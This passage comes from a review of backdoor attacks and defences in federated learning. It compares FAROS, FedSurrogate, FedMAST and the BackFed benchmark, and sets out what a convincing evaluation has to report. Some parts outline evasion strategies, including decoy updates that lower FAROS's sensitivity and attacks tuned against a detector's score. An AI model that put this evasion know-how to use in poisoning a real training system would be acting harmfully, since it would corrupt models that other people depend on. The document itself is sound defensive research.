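FLAME stopped these attacks just as well, so FedSurrogate's advantage is that it rejects fewer honest clients and loses less accuracy. Abacha and colleagues did not test 3DFed, which evaded FLAME on the same dataset in Wan and colleagues' tests.

FedSurrogate also needs well over half of the clients to be honest. It kept the ASR below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but the ASR rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

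### Adjusting sensitivity to each round

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how sensitive the server's measurement is than on what it measures. Its defence builds on Scope (2025), which exaggerates the larger entries in each update before comparing directions, by raising every entry to a power φ and keeping its sign. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the first goes from three times the size of the second to nine times.

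Scope uses a fixed φ. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit this by varying how stealthy its updates are, and they recalculate φ each round from D, the spread of the updates' directions:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−k · D)

Here φ_max is the largest power allowed and k controls how quickly φ falls. When the updates are close together, any attack must be subtle, so the server exaggerates more. When they are scattered, it exaggerates less, to avoid rejecting honest clients with unusual data.

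The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates are most similar to everyone else's, and accepts the updates closest to that group's average. Because this step checks where updates lie relative to each other, colluders who send similar updates may be able to exploit it, as they did with Multi-Krum.

On CIFAR-10, FAROS had an ASR of 0.5% under model replacement and 3.4% under constrain-and-scale, compared with 1.6% and 4.6% for Scope. Its advantage against a third attack, which uses rare inputs and projection, is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. FAROS's ASR is 2.67% in the results table but 4.67% in the discussion, compared with 5.12% for Scope. On EMNIST, FAROS beats Scope by 12.3 points in the table but by only 0.3 in the discussion.

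Hu and colleagues also tested the two additions separately against the third attack on CIFAR-10. Adjusting φ alone raised the ASR from Scope's 6.0% to 8.2%, and the core group alone raised it to 6.9%. Using both lowered it to 4.4%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as synergy, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

### Attackers who know the defence

Subramanian and colleagues built an attack to evade FedMAST. The attacker knows which features the server uses, but not its thresholds, its records or the other clients' current updates. It trains several honest models to estimate what normal updates look like, then puts the backdoor in a few critical layers. It hides the backdoor by adding noise to the other layers, turning the update towards the honest average and adjusting the update's length. It relaxes these measures if they weaken the backdoor too much.

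FedMAST rejected all of these updates and kept the ASR to 1.0%, compared with 26.2% under FLAME and 99.8% under Multi-Krum. But each of FedMAST's three main tests flagged at least 99.5% of them. The attack was designed to evade those tests but rarely evaded any of them, so the experiment barely tested the claim that evidence suppressed in one place will appear in another. A stronger attack would train directly against the server's scores. Subramanian and colleagues leave to future work attackers who optimise against the drift test or change identity.

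Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate against attackers with full knowledge of it. One attacker trained an honest model and made each layer of the backdoored update point in a similar direction to the honest update. Another put the backdoor only in the layers where the honest and backdoored updates already agreed most. FedSurrogate detected 99.8% of both attackers' updates on CIFAR-10, with ASRs of 1.3% and 2.5%. An existing attack on critical layers was harder to separate from honest updates: FedSurrogate detected 95.5% of the attack's updates and rejected 16.4% of honest ones, although the ASR was only 1.1%.

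Neither new attacker made full use of what it knew. Both tried to make their updates resemble honest ones, but neither trained against the score that accumulates over rounds, which Abacha and colleagues credit with catching them. Abacha and colleagues also report no ASR for these attacks under plain averaging, so the backdoors may have been weak to begin with.

Hu and colleagues did not test FAROS against 3DFed or against an attacker who knew about the defence. The three attacks they used date from 2020 or earlier, and none is designed to switch between stealth and strength from round to round, which the adjustable φ is meant to counter. An attacker who knew the formula could also influence φ, because the server calculates the spread D from all updates, including malicious ones. A few decoy updates pointing in unusual directions would increase D and lower φ, making the server less sensitive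 to the backdoored updates in the same round.

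## How far the published results can be trusted

Tests of the same defence can produce opposite results. On CIFAR-10, Abacha and colleagues found that FLAME held the attack success rate (ASR) to an average of 1.8%, but Dao and colleagues found that a fixed trigger reached 84.2% against it. Abacha and colleagues had four attackers among 20 clients in every round, while Dao and colleagues usually had one or two among ten and sometimes none. Other settings also differed, so these results alone don't show what caused the gap.

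### Choices that change the outcome

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About half used IID data, about 40% relied on simple attacks such as flipping labels, and only 24% considered systems with thousands of clients or more. About 30% used only MNIST, which is so easy to learn that an attack may fail even without a defence. With 20% of clients malicious, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues used attacks that only try to lower accuracy, so their figures don't measure backdoors directly.

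Wan and colleagues guaranteed attackers a place in every round, which favours attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. If 20 of their 100 clients had been malicious and the server had drawn 20 at random, each round would still have included four attackers on average, but often two or six.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the server randomly selects ten of 100 clients, an attacker must control about 71 clients to have a 99% chance that at least four are selected. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance of selecting one particular client five times in a row. If an attacker controls ten clients, the server selects at least one of them in about two-thirds of rounds, so the attacker would be present in five consecutive rounds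 about 13% of the time.

Uneven data can help an attacker hide, but it can also make a backdoor harder to plant. Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. When they made the data more uneven by lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 88% to 86%. With another common way of splitting the data, which creates groups of clients with similar data, accuracy was still 75% at the most uneven setting.

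Chen and colleagues found that backdoors became weaker and less reliable when clients differed in their data, hardware and connections. Their server used plain averaging with no defence, so these differences could not have helped the attackers avoid detection. The effect also varied by task. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but on Texas100, a set of hospital records, only the attack using rare inputs was consistently effective. Model replacement was among the weaker attacks there, but it depends on enlarging the malicious updates, which Chen and colleagues rule out as impractical and so apparently did not do.

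Results can also depend on whether attackers share training data. Neurotoxin's backdoors, for example, last longer when they do. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client its own data. They point out that optimised triggers require coordination. In A3FL, for instance, one client creates the trigger and passes it to the others. Training IBA's generator could also make a client miss the server's deadline.

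Most backdoor studies start the attack after the model has converged, which favours the attacker. Slow convergence also helps the attacker. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier MNIST experiment in which 2,000 rounds of a slow training method gave an attacker time to cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, they reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

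Mistakes in code can also distort results. Besides the error in 3DFed's version of DeepSight, Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image for the network, whereas a real attacker would have to add it to the original image. They also found that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data for poisoning and testing, so its reported success may partly be due to memorisation.

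### What BackFed measured

Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run attacks and defences under the same conditions. It includes 14 attacks. Seven poison only the training data, and the rest also manipulate training or the update. The 17 defences are nine robust aggregation rules, six detectors, one method applied after aggregation and one that runs on the clients.

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, sampling ten of 100 clients per round, and FEMNIST, sampling 30 of 3,550. The attacker controls 10% of clients. For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues first train a model to 74% accuracy over 2,000 rounds without attackers. They then run 300 rounds with the defence on, so that training can adjust to it. The attack lasts for the next 300 rounds, after which they measure how long the backdoor survives over another 300 rounds without attackers.

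The table gives the detectors' reported true positive rate and precision against the fixed-pattern attack, in per cent. Precision is the share of rejected updates that are malicious. Both measures count only rounds with at least one attacker.

| Detector | Malicious updates rejected, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates rejected, FEMNIST | Precision, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
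| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 10.7 | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 13.5 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 6.7 | 93.7 | 58.1 |

A server that rejected clients at random would have a precision of about 15% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on FEMNIST, because those are the average shares of malicious updates in the rounds counted. FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision than that on CIFAR-10, so they rejected honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones. On FEMNIST, FLAME caught most of the malicious updates mainly because it rejected about half of all updates, and FLDetector did no better than chance.

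DeepSight was the worst defence on one dataset and the best on the other, FEMNIST, while RFLBAT caught fewer attackers on FEMNIST. DeepSight may have done better on FEMNIST because each round has about three attackers instead of one or two, and it seems to work better against larger groups. FEMNIST also has 62 classes, so the output layer contains more information about what each client trained on. Differences in the network and in how the data were divided could also have contributed. A paper that tested only one of these datasets could have reported either that attackers easily evade DeepSight or that it catches nearly all of them, depending on the dataset.

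Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which the operator of a real server would have to guess. It rejected that many updates, so its precision and true positive rate are equal. About a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds had no attacker, so a server that always rejected one update would reject an honest one in each of those rounds.

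Even with the correct number, Multi-Krum did poorly on FEMNIST. It caught 2.1% of malicious updates in the attack using rare inputs and 0.2% in the IBA attack, whereas random rejection would have caught about 10%. The malicious updates must have been closer to their neighbours than most honest ones. Multi-Krum's CIFAR-10 result therefore doesn't support using distance as a general test for backdoors.

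High detection rates on FEMNIST also don't show that the detectors stopped a backdoor. DeepSight rejected 93.7% of malicious updates in the distributed backdoor attack, but that attack's ASR was only 0.2% with no defence. Dao and colleagues don't report ASR under any of the detectors on FEMNIST, so how much harm the detectors prevented there is unknown.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Dao and colleagues also measured how many honest updates each detector rejected in rounds without attackers. The false positive rate was 39.3% for FLAME, 25.6% for DeepSight, 7.7% for RFLBAT, 5% for FLDetector and 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator. Multi-Krum's was zero, but only because its input for the number of attackers was set to zero.

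These figures appear in an appendix section on FEMNIST, but they probably come from CIFAR-10. The fixed-pattern results above imply that BackdoorIndicator rejected roughly 90% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 and only about 12% on FEMNIST. The appendix rates for BackdoorIndicator, DeepSight and FLDetector all fit CIFAR-10 much better.

False alarms matter more as attackers become rarer. If a share p of updates is malicious, and the detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, then

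precision = p · T / (p · T + (1 − p) · F)

Suppose a detector catches every malicious update but has FLAME's false positive rate of 39.3%. If 0.1% of 100,000 updates were malicious, it would reject those 100 and also 39,261 benign ones, so only one rejection in 394 would be correct. If 10% were malicious, as in many experiments, 22% of rejections would be correct.

Banning rejected clients, one possible response to decoys, would then be impractical. If rejections were independent, fewer than 1% of honest clients would get through ten rounds without being rejected. In practice fewer would be banned, because the same clients tend to be rejected repeatedly.

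Average accuracy may barely fall even when the server discards many honest updates. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FLAME discarded more than a third of the honest updates, yet accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging. BackdoorIndicator's much higher false positive rate lowered accuracy to 61.3%. Results for individual clients would show which ones did worse, but only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed reported them.

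In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also criticise existing detectors for rejecting many honest clients. In their own defence, SafeFL, the server creates artificial data from the sequence of past global models and measures each client's error on them. One version accepts only clients whose error is below the median. As described, that rule would reject about half the clients in every round, even if all were honest. A second version groups clients with similar errors, so it doesn't have to reject a fixed share.

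### How many clients an attacker could control

Experiments with 10% or 20% malicious clients may describe a threat that large systems rarely face. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note that Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They argue that realistic shares are at most 0.1% for attackers who can only poison a device's data and 0.01% for those who can also alter its updates.

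Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take full control of them, rent a network of hacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid security scans and keep up with changes to the training software. They note that the same access could be used to steal passwords or commit bank fraud, and that an insider who could reach a tenth or more of an app's users would probably control the training server too.

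In their experiments, the server sampled 25 to 50 clients per round from a pool of 1,000 to 34,000. At the attacker shares they consider realistic, attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as the rules that need more computation. Plain averaging also held up fairly well, though the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. For attackers who alter updates on FEMNIST, the reported accuracy loss is 10 points in the introduction and about 2 in the results section.

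These experiments used attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, so the results may not hold for backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients out of 80,000 (0.01%) to backdoor their word predictor, but that result applies only to a server without a norm threshold.

The earlier clipping example gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to plant a backdoor if 0.01% of updates were malicious. With a threshold of 2, attackers would move the model by an average of 0.0002 units a round. A backdoor 2 units away would take 10,000 rounds even if honest training undid none of their progress. If honest training undid 10% of their accumulated progress each round, the attack would stall at 0.002 units. A backdoor 0.1 units away could take 500 rounds, but only if honest training undid almost none of the progress, as might happen with rare inputs.

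Attacks like IBA are an exception, because one compromised phone might be enough to design a trigger that works on a clean model.

The percentage of clients an attacker controls is also a poor measure of an attack's cost, because the attacker pays for each device. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million for the phones alone, while 1% of 10,000 clients would cost $2,500. The argument that large attacker shares are unrealistic is therefore much stronger for Gboard than for a small app. It also depends on the operator blocking fake accounts, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume.

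When the clients are organisations, a single attacker can be a large share of them. In a group of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital is 10% of the clients and would normally take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider tampering with updates unlikely in this setting because the parties are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. Their experiments didn't test this judgement about incentives and security practice.

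Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of their case. Khan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, trained a next-word predictor on data from about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, sampling 50 per round. Plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. They also argue that defences such as FLDetector, which need a history of each client's updates, don't suit systems where clients rarely take part again. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a threat when 1% to 10% of clients are malicious, but a less consistent one than earlier experiments suggested.

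*XFED* (2026) presents an attack on overall accuracy that doesn't require malicious clients to cooperate. In tests with a small number of clients, only FLTrust limited the attack at every share of malicious clients from 1% to 30%. Other tests sampled 100 of 10,000 clients per round. These results make a lack of coordination between compromised devices less reassuring, but even the lowest share tested was 100 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who alter updates.

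None of these experiments tests whether an attack like 3DFed can plant a backdoor in a very large system when perhaps one client in 10,000 is malicious and the server clips updates. If the server sampled 50 clients per round, a malicious client would appear in only about one round in 200, and two colluding clients would rarely appear together. This would make 3DFed's noise masks, decoys and feedback all harder to use.

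Attackers may face much simpler defences in most deployments than in the literature. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, and only three offer an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. An attacker whose target uses plain averaging has little practical need to evade RFLBAT or FLAME.

### What a convincing test must report

A claim that an attack evades a defence needs evidence about both the updates and the backdoor. A paper should report the share of malicious updates that the server accepted, counting decoys separately from updates that carry the backdoor. It should also report the attack success rate (ASR) under the defence, under plain averaging with the same attackers, and on a clean model with the same trigger. Otherwise, a high ASR could come from an adversarial trigger that fools even a clean model, and a low ASR could mean that the attack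 fails even without the defence.

A paper should report how many attackers there are and how they enter each round, so that readers can work out how often attackers appear in the same round. It should also state whether attackers share data and when the attack begins. A useful test would include random sampling and several proportions of attackers, down to 0.1% or less if the claim is about phones. Results from at least two datasets whose clients vary in different ways would guard against reversals like DeepSight's.

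A single final ASR isn't enough to judge an attack. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the average and standard deviation of the ASR over the last tenth of training, together with main-task accuracy over the same rounds. The distributed backdoor attack reached a high ASR in one of their tests on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, but main-task accuracy collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show whether a small difference between two attacks is more than chance.

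Papers that evaluate a defence should report false positives in rounds with and without attackers, and state what information the server had in advance. They should also test attackers who know the defence and optimise against its actual score. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector against such an attacker. Their malicious client calculates the update that the server will predict for it, then adds a change about as large as the usual prediction error. FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in all but one of the settings they tried.

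When an attack combines several techniques, researchers also need to test it with each one removed in turn, keeping the number of malicious clients the same. To show that the attack can pass a layered defence, they have to run the checks together on the same updates. They should first confirm that their copy of each defence reproduces its published results against an older attack. This might have exposed the faulty DeepSight code before anyone relied on it.
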